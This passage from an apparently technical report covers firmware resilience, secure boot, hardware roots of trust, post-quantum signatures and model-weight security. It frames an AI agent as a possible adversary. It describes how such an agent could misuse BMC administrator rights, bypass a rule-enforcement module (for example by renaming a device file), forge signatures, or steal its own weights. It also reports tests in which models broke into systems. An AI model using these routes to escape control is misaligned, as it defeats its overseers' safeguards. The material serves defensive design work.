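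Wan and colleagues assumed that a learned system could not bypass their gate. Regenscheid requires something similar of hardware makers. Firmware should be changed only through a signed update or a procedure that needs someone at the machine. If the server copies firmware into working memory, it must also protect that copy, or the firmware must finish its work before the operating system starts. Triton broke into a Tricon by changing this kind of copy.

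Settings are harder to protect because the operating system needs to change some of them. Regenscheid warns that a hostile program can use the official interface to make a valid but wrong change, much as the drone's agent could enter a dangerous battery threshold. The draft therefore calls for range checks, an administrator's approval and a protected backup of important settings. A device must also be able to return to factory defaults, and the repair process must not rely on the settings being repaired.

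### Protected, recoverable and resilient servers

A manufacturer can meet some of these requirements without the others, so the draft defines three grades:

| Grade | What each critical part must do | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Block unauthorised changes | If a change gets through, the part may be unable to repair itself |
| Recoverable | Detect a change and restore good firmware | An intruder may succeed in making the change |
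| Resilient | Both | The server may be out of service during the repair |

Samsung Knox's *NIST requirements*, a phone maker's summary of the final guidelines, also defines a resilient platform as both protected and recoverable.

A part is critical if the server needs it to start or to return to full operation, and a server earns the grade only if every critical part meets it. If an intruder can permanently disable a server by erasing the firmware in its power supply, the server is not resilient, even if its main processor is excellent. A buyer should ask a vendor which parts its claim covers.

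### Where the recovery image is and who may change it

The recovery image may be stored in the server, for example on a second flash chip, or on another machine. A local copy works without a network and is usually faster. A remote copy suits parts with little storage, but the server must check its signature before installing it. Regenscheid recommends supporting both.

The draft requires that an attack on the running firmware cannot by itself make the firmware unrecoverable. The server must protect a local recovery image from unauthorised changes, and only a signed update or someone physically present may replace it.

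The NIST guidelines also say that the recovery image "should" have protection independent of the running firmware's. NIST uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a manufacturer could put both behind the same signature check and still follow the mandatory rules. That saves money, but one flaw in the check, or one stolen key, would then expose both copies.

In Regenscheid's draft, pressing a dedicated button or moving a jumper on the circuit board would count as physical presence, but using a remote console would not, and neither would anything that malware could imitate. Data centres often can't work this way, because staff would have to visit thousands of machines, so the draft also lets administrators approve changes remotely with credentials. The server will treat an AI agent with those credentials as an administrator.

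Restoring an intact recovery image can still leave a server vulnerable. If a policy specifies which version to install, that may be the version the intruder has just exploited, and Regenscheid warns of a repeating cycle of attack and recovery. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* suggests a limited recovery image that does little more than start an update. Such an image contains less code, so it goes out of date more slowly, but its update program still has to be secure.

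### Measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot stops a program that fails its check. Measured boot lets the program run but records what it was. Each program in the start-up sequence computes the hash of the next and sends it to a security chip such as a TPM. The chip doesn't store the hash directly. It combines the hash with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

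If three programs with hashes a, b and c run in turn and the register starts at 0, the register ends up containing H(H(H(0, a), b), c). Changing any of the three programs, or their order, gives a different result. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a hostile program that starts third can't remove the record of its own hash.

Remote attestation sends this record to another computer. The security chip signs the register's value together with a nonce, like the one in Cider's tickets, and the other computer checks whether the value matches what it expects.

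MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe a related method called DICE, which also changes the server's keys when its firmware changes. The chip starts with a secret s₀ that is unique to it and derives a new secret for each stage:

s₁ = F(s₀, hash of firmware 1)

s₂ = F(s₁, hash of firmware 2)

where F is a one-way function. Altered firmware has a different hash and so gets a different secret. It can't sign reports as the genuine firmware would, or read data that only the genuine firmware's keys can decrypt.

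None of this stops altered firmware from running. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) distinguishes checks that the machine enforces on itself from remote attestation, which lets an outsider judge the machine's condition. If the outsider finds a mismatch and nobody acts on it, the server keeps running. Cider acted on its reports by refusing tickets to devices with unapproved software. A data centre could similarly refuse a server network access until its report matches the expected values.

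The weakest point of measured boot is the program that takes the first measurement, because nothing measures it. *BootKeeper* (2019) points out that in some computers this program has no hardware protection and arrives as part of an ordinary firmware update. An attacker who replaces the firmware can therefore also replace this program with one that reports the expected hashes. To prevent this, measured boot needs a write-protected or permanent first stage, as secure boot does. Measured boot also records only what the server loads at start-up, so it can miss a program that someone alters in memory afterward.

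### BlackLotus: an old program with a valid signature

ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit myth confirmed* (2023) describes malware that starts before Windows does. BlackLotus worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers with secure boot switched on. It used a flaw in a Windows start-up program, which Microsoft had fixed more than a year earlier, in January 2022. Secure boot still accepted the old version of the program because its signature was valid and Microsoft had not yet revoked it. BlackLotus brought its own copy of the old version, so installing the fix gave no protection.

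Chromebooks solve this rollback problem with version counters, which work because Google issues all the firmware for a given Chromebook. Most PCs and servers follow UEFI, a shared standard for start-up firmware, and have to start programs from many companies that don't share a version numbering system. UEFI secure boot instead uses a list of what to accept and a list of what to reject, called dbx, which Microsoft manages.

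ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* explains that when a signed program has a serious flaw, Microsoft usually adds that file's hash to dbx and only occasionally revokes a whole certificate. ESET considers this far from ideal because every flawed version of every program needs its own entry. Binarly, a firmware security company, agrees in *From Trust to Trouble* that dbx has problems but calls it the only way to stop UEFI firmware from running vulnerable start-up programs.

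Revoking a program also stops any computer that still needs it from starting, and any recovery USB stick that contains it from booting, which may explain some of the delay. Administrators therefore have to update their recovery images before the reject list, or risk having no image that works.

Microsoft eventually revoked the programs that BlackLotus relied on, but others remained. According to Softprom's *ESET Research*, ESET disclosed on 14 July 2026 that attackers could bypass secure boot with 11 old start-up programs signed by Microsoft. These were versions of shim, a small program that lets Linux and some repair tools start on computers that use secure boot. An attacker could bring one to a machine even if its owner had never used the tool it came from. Microsoft has since revoked all 11.

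Regenscheid's draft would not have prevented either case by itself. It classes the program that loads the operating system as software, outside the platform, so a server could qualify as resilient and still start BlackLotus. The draft does require the server to protect the secure boot lists from tampering, as critical data, but that protection is little help if the lists are out of date.

### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

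Keeping the list up to date became harder when Microsoft's original secure boot certificates, which date from 2011, expired between June and October 2026. Computers normally still start, because UEFI firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a start-up program's signature.

Microsoft issued replacement certificates in 2023. A computer without them can't accept later start-up programs or additions to the reject list if Microsoft signs them only with the new keys. The computer still starts normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect that its protection is gradually getting worse.

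Restoring a server's factory settings can also undo the replacement. If those settings predate 2023, the server gets back its old certificates and an old reject list. It would then accept programs that Microsoft has since revoked, until someone updated the lists.

### Supermicro: a check that needed three rounds of fixes

BlackLotus got past a signature check that worked as designed. In the BMCs of Supermicro, a large server manufacturer, the check itself was faulty.

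In January 2025 Supermicro released a fix for a flaw in how its BMCs validate new firmware, which Nvidia's security researchers had found. Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust* that the BMC relied on information inside the uploaded file to decide which parts to check. Because the signature didn't cover everything the BMC installed, someone with administrator access could prepare altered firmware that the BMC would accept as genuine, without breaking the signature's cryptography.

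Ivanov, a researcher at Binarly, found a way around the fix and discovered a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards. Binarly disclosed both in September 2025. One of the affected boards had a root-of-trust feature that should have caught altered firmware at the next start. But the feature checked only the first programs in the BMC's start-up sequence, not the kernel, so an altered kernel still ran.

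Binarly had also reported earlier that parts of the board's start-up check used test keys instead of production keys. Supermicro had replied that other code checked the firmware with the production keys, but Ivanov answers that the new flaw was in that other code. A second check makes a faulty first one less worrying only if somebody has tested the second as thoroughly as the first.

Supermicro's next fixes were also incomplete. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) describes bypassing both of them. Supermicro then released a third round of fixes in January 2026. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that it closed the flaws and prevented downgrades to the vulnerable versions. The process had taken more than a year.

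Two weaknesses remained. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, so the old, flawed firmware still had valid signatures and only the other checks kept it out. On one board, Supermicro had put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full rights on the BMC could bypass them. The earlier checks had run in an isolated environment, and Ivanov saw no clear reason for the move.

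Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* on the January flaws lists more than 100 affected board models and rates both flaws 7.2 out of 10 for severity. The score is not higher because an attacker needed administrator rights on the BMC. Supermicro knew of no malicious use. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* adds that an attacker might instead trick an administrator into installing the altered firmware. That firmware would survive restarts of the BMC and give the attacker access to the server's main operating system.

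Needing administrator rights on the BMC may be less of an obstacle for an AI agent on the server than it seems. Companies increasingly give agents maintenance work, and an agent that updates servers needs those rights.

Another flaw followed in June 2026. An administrator could run unintended commands on the BMC by entering specially chosen text in its email settings, and this could permanently compromise the controller. Supermicro's bulletin credits the discovery to the security team of CoreWeave, which rents out servers for AI work. Correcting the signature check could not have prevented this, because the flaw was not in that check.

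### Would a write-protected recovery image have survived?

In each of these cases, a recovery image behind a hardware lock like a Chromebook's would probably have survived. It would not have been enough to make the server safe again:

| Case | Where the harmful or outdated data is | Would the image survive? | What restoring it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackLotus and the old shims | Start-up files on the disk | Yes | The server accepts the same old programs until someone updates the reject list |
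| Expired certificates | The secure boot lists | Yes | An old image may bring back old lists |
| Supermicro's validation flaws | The BMC's flash memory | Yes, if the update process cannot write to it | An image from before the fixes contains the same faulty check |

The condition in the last row matters most. If the BMC could replace its recovery image through the same update process, an intruder who fooled the check could replace both copies. Regenscheid's recommendation of independent protection addresses this danger, which is a good reason to treat it as a requirement.

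A hardware lock also has to be in the right component. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists a June 2024 notice about a potential weakness in the flash-protection features of three generations of AMD server processors. The processor provides those features, whereas in a Chromebook the flash chip itself blocks writes. Two servers with "write-protected" firmware may therefore depend on quite different hardware for that protection.

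With a physical lock, somebody has to visit the server to update the recovery image. Winbond's *NIST SP800-193 Resiliency* describes a compromise, a flash chip that accepts changes to a protected region only from someone who proves they know a secret key. The chip keeps its copy of the key where software can't read it, and each server has a different key, so breaking into one server doesn't expose the others. A data centre could then update its recovery images remotely. But copies of the keys also have to be stored outside the chips, and an agent that reached those copies could rewrite every image.

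Someone also has to start the recovery, and on many servers an administrator would do that through the BMC. The administrator can't rely on this if the BMC itself needs repair, because altered BMC firmware could ignore the command or falsely report that it had carried it out.

### Separate chips for the root of trust

Newer servers deal with this by giving the root of trust its own processor. A platform root of trust holds other components, such as the BMC, in reset while it checks their firmware, and lets them start only if the firmware passes. Google's Ti50 chip does much the same in a Chromebook.

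MacDonald and colleagues examine three open projects in this area:

- OpenTitan is a design for a separate security microcontroller. Its permanent first program checks the next one against keys in memory that the manufacturer can write only once. That program then checks the owner's firmware and limits what it can reach. OpenTitan already ships in Chromebooks.
- Caliptra is a smaller block that chip makers build into data-centre processors. It also starts from permanent code, and afterwards accepts more than 100 kinds of command from the rest of the chip.
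- OpenPRoT is firmware for platform roots of trust. It handles attestation and signed updates for a server's other components.

These designs are also meant to withstand physical interference, such as a voltage glitch that flips a bit during a check. Ordinary software stores "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, which differ in a single bit. OpenTitan's start-up code uses 1,849 and 468, which differ in eight bits, so one flipped bit can't turn a failed check into a successful one. The code also repeats some comparisons in case a glitch makes the processor skip the first one.

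An open design lets outsiders look for mistakes, which Milliron could not do with the closed start-up program in Google's Cr50. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search the three projects, whose whole purpose is security, and maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs. The count includes cases where a required safeguard was missing, and a bug could qualify without a demonstrated attack on a real chip.

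A learned system might look for bugs like an older one in Caliptra, whose firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had the necessary privileges. Software on the main processor without those privileges could interrupt Caliptra's service or read and write memory directly. The bug itself corrupted no memory and caused no crashes, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

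In a test on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's main firmware, the best model's search found only 17, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. Developers can correct most of these bugs with an update, but a flaw in the permanent first program stays for the life of the chip, as it did in the Nintendo Switch.

Recovery is less developed than checking, at least in OpenPRoT. In June 2026 its specification explained NIST's three principles, but the sections on how the root of trust and the connected devices would meet them still read "TBD". Without a good copy of the firmware to install, a chip that refuses to start bad firmware protects the server but leaves it unusable.

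For the drone company's server, that is usually acceptable. Unlike a drone in flight, a server doesn't fall when it loses power, so the simplest fallback is to switch it off, provided that the drones can land without it. The company should put the power switch outside the server, for example in a power strip on a network that neither the agent nor the BMC can reach. The power strip probably has firmware too, but far less of it, and the agent never needs to update it.

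## When the learned system can find flaws in code and cryptography

MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search security chips for bugs so that the maintainers could fix them. A learned system at threat level 3 would run the same kind of search for its own use. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a design meant to withstand such a system. They claim its safety rules hold even if the AI is infinitely intelligent, has read all the source code and is trying to cause a catastrophe.

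Their proof assumes that the trusted code has no mistakes and that nobody can forge a digital signature. AI-assisted research in 2025 and 2026 gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

### A rule checker between the AI and the car

The main example is a self-driving car. The AI runs on one computer, and a second computer, the controller, has the only connections to the steering, motors, brakes, cameras and radar. The AI can only send commands to a program on the controller called the rule enforcement module. The module checks each command against a set of rules and the car's current state, then passes the command on, corrects it or replaces it. For example, if a command sets a steering angle above the maximum for the car's speed, the module uses the maximum instead.

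Traffic specialists write the rules in nearly ordinary language, and the module translates them into a restricted form with no randomness. The module loads only rules with valid signatures. To sign a rule, an official plugs a USB key into a terminal that stays offline and is switched off between signings. A chip in the USB key signs the rule's hash without releasing the private key. A second terminal signs the module. When the car starts, a TPM and a chain of signature checks verify the controller's operating system and the module, much as on a Chromebook.

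This is a gate in Wan and colleagues' sense, but Wang and colleagues also try to show why the AI cannot bypass it.

### What the proof needs

The argument depends on these assumptions about the machine and the people around it:

- The AI and the machine it controls run on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks.
- People can write rules that keep the machine safe if the module always enforces them.
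- The module and the signing programs do exactly what their specifications say.
- The TPM-based platform protects itself, and the signing chips never leak a private key.

It also needs three assumptions about cryptography: that each public key matches only one private key, that checking a signature with the right public key gives back exactly what the owner signed, and that two different files never have the same hash.

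If the start-up check passes, the loaded module has the same hash as the genuine one, so it is the genuine one. The same reasoning applies to the rules. A genuine module with genuine rules sends the car only acceptable commands, whatever the AI outputs.

The assumptions do nearly all the work. The proof writes the start-up check as

verify(sign(hash(genuine module), private key), public key) = hash(loaded module)

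The left-hand side assumes that the signature came from signing the genuine module. The model does not represent signatures made up by an attacker, so the proof does not rule out forgery.

The proof also assumes that the rules can turn any command into an acceptable one in every state of the car. No rule can do that for a car 5 metres from a wall at 100 km/h, so the proof needs something like the Simplex architecture's recoverable states. Wang and colleagues list nine routes of attack, but they don't include an AI persuading an official to sign a bad rule. Requiring several people to sign, which they give as an option, would make that harder.

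The researchers built a prototype and tested parts of it. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes across grid maps. On the largest maps, which were 7 squares by 7, it succeeded 10% of the time alone and 100% when the module rejected each illegal step and prompted it for another. In other tests, Linux refused to load a module or rule file that the researchers had altered, and a small program inside Linux stopped a "malicious AI" process from opening the file that represented the motors.

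The published code for that last protection recognises the motor file by its name. A Linux administrator can create a second file for the same device under another name, so an intruder with full rights on the controller could probably bypass the protection. The code is only a prototype and the flaw would be easy to fix, but an AI that had read all the source code, as the threat model assumes, would look for flaws of this kind.

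### Flaws in start-up code

In 2025 Microsoft reported that it had used an AI tool, Security Copilot, to look for flaws in three open-source boot loaders, the programs that load an operating system. GRUB2 commonly starts Linux on PCs and servers. U-Boot and Barebox start smaller devices, and U-Boot also loads the hypervisor on the boards that Martins and Pinto tested. Microsoft found 20 flaws: 11 in GRUB2, 4 in U-Boot and 5 in Barebox. The maintainers released fixes in February 2025.

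The researchers still did much of the work, using conventional analysis tools and random testing and reading the code themselves. They asked Copilot for the five most pressing problems in one part of GRUB2. Three were false alarms, one was real but not exploitable, and one was a serious flaw. They then had Copilot look for the same pattern in other files and in projects that had probably copied code from GRUB2. Microsoft estimates that Copilot saved about a week.

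One of the mistakes is simple arithmetic. To read a certain kind of link from a disk, GRUB2 takes the link's length from the disk and reserves that many bytes of memory plus one. It stores the length as a 64-bit number, which can be no larger than 2⁶⁴ − 1. If an attacker's disk gives exactly that length, then

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 1 = 0

because the number wraps round like a car's mileage counter. GRUB2 reserves no memory and then copies the attacker's data over whatever comes next. GRUB2 already had a function for adding safely, but its programmers had not used it everywhere. An attacker could use the GRUB2 flaws to bypass secure boot, whereas those in U-Boot and Barebox probably require physical access.

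GRUB2 is an easy target in one respect, because it contains code for reading images, fonts, network messages and many kinds of disk. The 64 confirmed bugs that MacDonald and colleagues found in 2026 are more worrying, because they were in projects whose whole purpose is security.

### Would small, verified code be safe?

The best reply is to leave less code to search. Suppose, purely for illustration, that careful programmers leave one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines on average, scattered at random. The chance that a program of n lines contains at least one is then

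1 − e^(−n/10,000)

That gives about 5% for a 500-line rule checker, 57% for a hypervisor the size of Bao, and 90% for Cider's 23,000 lines. The true rate is unknown and surely varies, but the advantage of a very short program doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Some parts of the designs described earlier have such proofs, including the seL4 hypervisor (for some of its properties) and the library that checks signatures in Cider's start-up code.

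Wang and colleagues argue that engineers could verify their rule module too, since it takes a limited range of inputs and its output depends only on those inputs. They name suitable tools but report no proof for their prototype. They also suggest building the module from existing rule engines, such as Drools, and running it on Linux. A proof about the rule engine would not cover the millions of lines of Linux code it runs on. They point out that these engines have been used in industry for years, but GRUB2 had also been used for years and still contained flaws.

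A proof also covers only what is in the specification. If the specification omits a privilege check, a program without that check can still satisfy it.

Defenders can use the same AI tools, and they can fix the flaws they find in ordinary software. Write-protected code is easy to fix only before the product ships, so the drone company should search its landing code with the strongest tools available before locking it. The best model in MacDonald and colleagues' test missed half the known bugs, so the company should also keep the inputs simple enough to test completely. For example, the agent might be allowed to send the flight controller only a latitude and a longitude, each a 32-bit number that the code checks separately. Each number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and trying all the values of one takes 72 minutes at a million tests a second.

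### Can an AI forge a signature?

The signature methods that Wang and colleagues name depend on mathematical problems, which a clever method may solve without trying every key. They wrongly assume that trying every key is the only attack, and so they say that infinite intelligence would not help against cryptography. For that attack on a 256-bit key, they correctly calculate that 8 billion people with a 128-core processor each would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

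RSA, the method that Chromebooks use, shows how. Suppose Google chose the prime numbers 3 and 11. It would publish their product, 33, along with the number 3, and keep the private number 7, which is easy to calculate from the two primes. To sign a hash of 4, Google raises it to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384, remainder 16

The laptop raises the signature to the published power and gets the hash back:

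16³ = 4,096, remainder 4

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private number and sign anything. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, which no publicly known method can recover in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve signatures depend on a different problem, but solving it would also reveal the private key.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing a single program will not remove them. The companies had already told the US government.

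Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA and two other agencies confirmed in a joint statement the same day that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the discovery new and "valid".

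The companies and governments have not named any algorithm or said publicly whether the weaknesses would let someone forge signatures or only read encrypted messages. Some say there is no immediate threat to the public, and the others say there is no immediate, widespread threat. The companies add that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards that NIST has published.

The most specific public hint is unofficial. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Prince said AI companies had briefed him. All three signature methods that Wang and colleagues mention (RSA-3072, ECDSA and Ed25519) use RSA or elliptic curves.

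There is no public evidence that anyone can forge a firmware signature today. But the claim that an intelligent attacker could only try every key is no longer credible. Wang and colleagues' design could switch to other signature methods if its start-up hardware can switch too.

### What a forged signature would defeat

| Protection | What someone able to forge signatures could do |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | Start altered software that passes every check |
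| Signed updates and rules | Install altered firmware or safety rules |
| Recovery image with a signature check | Pass off an altered image as genuine |
| Authenticated watchdog timer | Write deferral tickets and postpone the reset for ever |
| Write-protect pin | Nothing, because the flash chip responds to a voltage, not a signature |
| True ROM | Nothing to the ROM itself, though the ROM may start forged software |
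| Offline copy | Nothing while it stays disconnected |

A forger still has to get the altered software onto the machine, either through the update system or by breaking in. At level 2 or 3, it is realistic to assume the forger can do this.

The write-protect pin protects only the code stored in write-protected memory. On a Chromebook, forged firmware could run from the rewritable part of the flash chip at every start. The recovery firmware would remain unchanged but would accept a forged recovery image. The delivery drone's landing routine should therefore run directly from write-protected memory, so that landing never depends on a signature check.

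A designer can reduce the dependence on signatures in other ways. The write-protected region could store a hash of the approved software so that the device can detect any change, but each update would then need a technician. Alternatively, the device and the server could share a secret key, as Winbond's remotely updated flash chips do with their owner. NIST does not plan to replace all such shared-key methods. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST still considers approved ones of at least 128-bit strength adequate against quantum computers. But the device must keep its copy of the key secret, which is unnecessary with a public key.

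### Hash-based signatures

Stern (2026) lists the algorithms that the NSA approves for national security systems. For firmware it recommends LMS or XMSS, which depend only on a hash function. The simplest scheme of this kind works as follows:

1. The signer creates 512 random secrets, two for each of the 256 bits in a file's hash, and publishes the hash of every secret.
2. To sign a file, the signer reveals one secret for each bit: the first of the pair if the bit is 0, the second if it is 1.
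3. The device hashes the revealed secrets and compares them with the published values.

Signing a different file would require secrets that the signer hasn't revealed, and finding them would mean reversing the hash function. A fast way to factor numbers wouldn't help.

Each set of secrets can safely sign only one file. If the signer used the same set for five files, an attacker would know both secrets for about 240 of the 256 bits. The attacker could then try variations of a harmful file until its hash matched the signed files' hashes on the other 16 bits, which would take about 65,000 attempts.

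LMS and XMSS use a more compact version. They combine many one-time keys in a tree of hashes, like the one over a Chromebook's disk blocks, so the device has to store only the top hash. A tree with ten levels below the top provides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, signatures. The signer must record which keys it has used. If somebody restores the signing machine from an old backup, the record will be out of date and the machine may use a key twice. NIST therefore requires special hardware for signing.

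### Lattice-based signatures

ML-DSA, the NSA's general-purpose choice, needs no such record. It depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The signer chooses lists of small secret numbers s and e, and publishes a large table of numbers A along with

t = As + e

Without the small error e, anyone could solve for s with school algebra. With it, nobody knows a practical method. To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh list of random small numbers y and calculates

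w = Ay

c = hash(message, w rounded off)

z = y + cs

The signature consists of c and z. The device calculates Az − ct, which equals w − ce. Because e is small, the result is close enough to w to round to the same value and give the same c. The device also checks that z is small, because forging a signature would be easy if z could be large.

The lattices in ML-DSA have extra algebraic structure that makes the scheme faster and its keys smaller. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased models, that in theory solves some of these structured problems faster than earlier methods. At the sizes used in practice, the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic still rates ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms available but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. OpenAI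 and Anthropic say the weaknesses they announced on 5 December are unrelated. In July, an AI model had also found an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

A panel of 21 independent cryptographers advised continuing the move to the new post-quantum standards, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The panel also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics. For example, a device could require both an LMS and an ML-DSA signature, so a forger would have to break both.

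A hash-based signature scheme is the more cautious choice for a root key that nobody can replace, because its security depends on fewer assumptions. The limit on how many signatures each key can make hardly matters for such a key. A Chromebook's root key, for example, signs only the second-level key, so 1,024 signatures would be enough for the laptop's lifetime.

### Migration dates

ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) and a statement from the NCSC (2026) give the main official dates:

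| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| New commercial equipment for US national security systems | Must support the new algorithms from 2027 |
| Older national security systems that cannot run them | Phased out by 2030 |
| Most sensitive other US federal systems | New signatures by 31 December 2031 |
| Anything that follows NIST standards | Old algorithms at the owner's risk after 2030, prohibited after 2035 |
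| Highest-priority British systems | 1 January 2031 |

These dates may change. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms but gave no new dates. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

### Devices with an old key in hardware

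An update can give an ordinary program a new signature method, but it often can't do the same for the code that checks the first piece of firmware, because that code and its public key are in ROM or write-protected memory. The NSA warned that algorithms in such hardware "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" and that owners may have to replace the equipment, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

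Adding a better check later in the start-up sequence doesn't solve the problem. If the ROM accepts an old RSA signature, an attacker who can forge one can replace the program that contains the better check. The first program can't be changed, which protects it from a learned system but also keeps its outdated key in place.

If the key can be replaced, the owner has to replace it before anyone can forge its signatures. The update that installs the new key must be signed with the old one, so an attacker who can forge that signature can install their own key and lock the owner out. After the change, the device must stop accepting the old key, or an attacker can keep using it, much as BlackLotus used old programs that Microsoft had not yet revoked.

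The replacement also has to fit on the hardware. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA wants operators to choose equipment with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. A drone with 2 megabytes of nearly full flash memory may have little room for them.

Before a new drone ships, the drone company should put a hash-based public key and its checking code in the write-protected region and leave space there for another method. Technicians can replace the key and code through the service switch if they have to. On a drone whose ROM accepts only RSA, the company should disable remote updates and install new software in person.

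## Model weights: a different thing to protect, by different means

The drone company loses nothing if a stranger copies its landing code, since PX4 already publishes it. The developer of the drone's AI agent does worry about copying, because the agent's abilities are in its model weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would pay only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a thief could also run it without the developer's safeguards.

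### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories would worry any company: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it through a forgotten copy or a wrong setting. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into data or networks (such as picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions), physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and bribing or blackmailing staff. In one AI-specific attack, the attacker asks the model a great many questions and trains an imitation on the answers, without needing the weights file.

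Attackers differ enormously in what they can do. RAND gives the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success, and the best-resourced state more than 80%. RAND therefore sorted attackers into five groups and set a security level for each:

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
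|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access control, logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through a restricted program, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
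| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are informed guesses, and a company that meets the requirements of one may still have its weights stolen.

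### What the laboratories have said since

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, found that every developer policy it compared included a commitment to protect model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. The developers have since described some of the measures they use.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported measures against non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. That July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI was keeping internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. It had also introduced biometric access controls and restricted employees to projects they had clearance for.

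Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls. For example, staff computers run only approved programs, and sensitive systems reject even valid credentials if the request comes from outside approved networks. This network restriction makes a stolen token useless on the thief's own computer. It would offer less protection against an agent already working on an approved machine, like the agent that found PocketOS's token in a file.

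In the same report, these controls are not expected to stop two kinds of attacker: states with chains of previously unknown flaws, and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, Anthropic wrote in its next risk report that no leading developer, itself included, could yet meet the standard needed to stop such attackers.

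A model could also steal its own weights. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it now had to guard against its own models hacking their way out. It published this after its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had already set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

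On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the delay was mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment with human values.

Four days later the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*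 (2026).

The rating is believable, at least for Anthropic. RAND level 3 covers insiders, and Anthropic's reports exclude the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic also seems to think level 3 is too low. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company's 2026 policy names RAND level 4 in its recommendations for the industry.

### Copying the weights and changing the fallback

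A thief who copies the weights leaves the original working, so the developer may never notice. The developer therefore watches for data going out. A program that disables the drone's landing controller might not reveal any secrets, so the drone company watches for anything being written to the controller.

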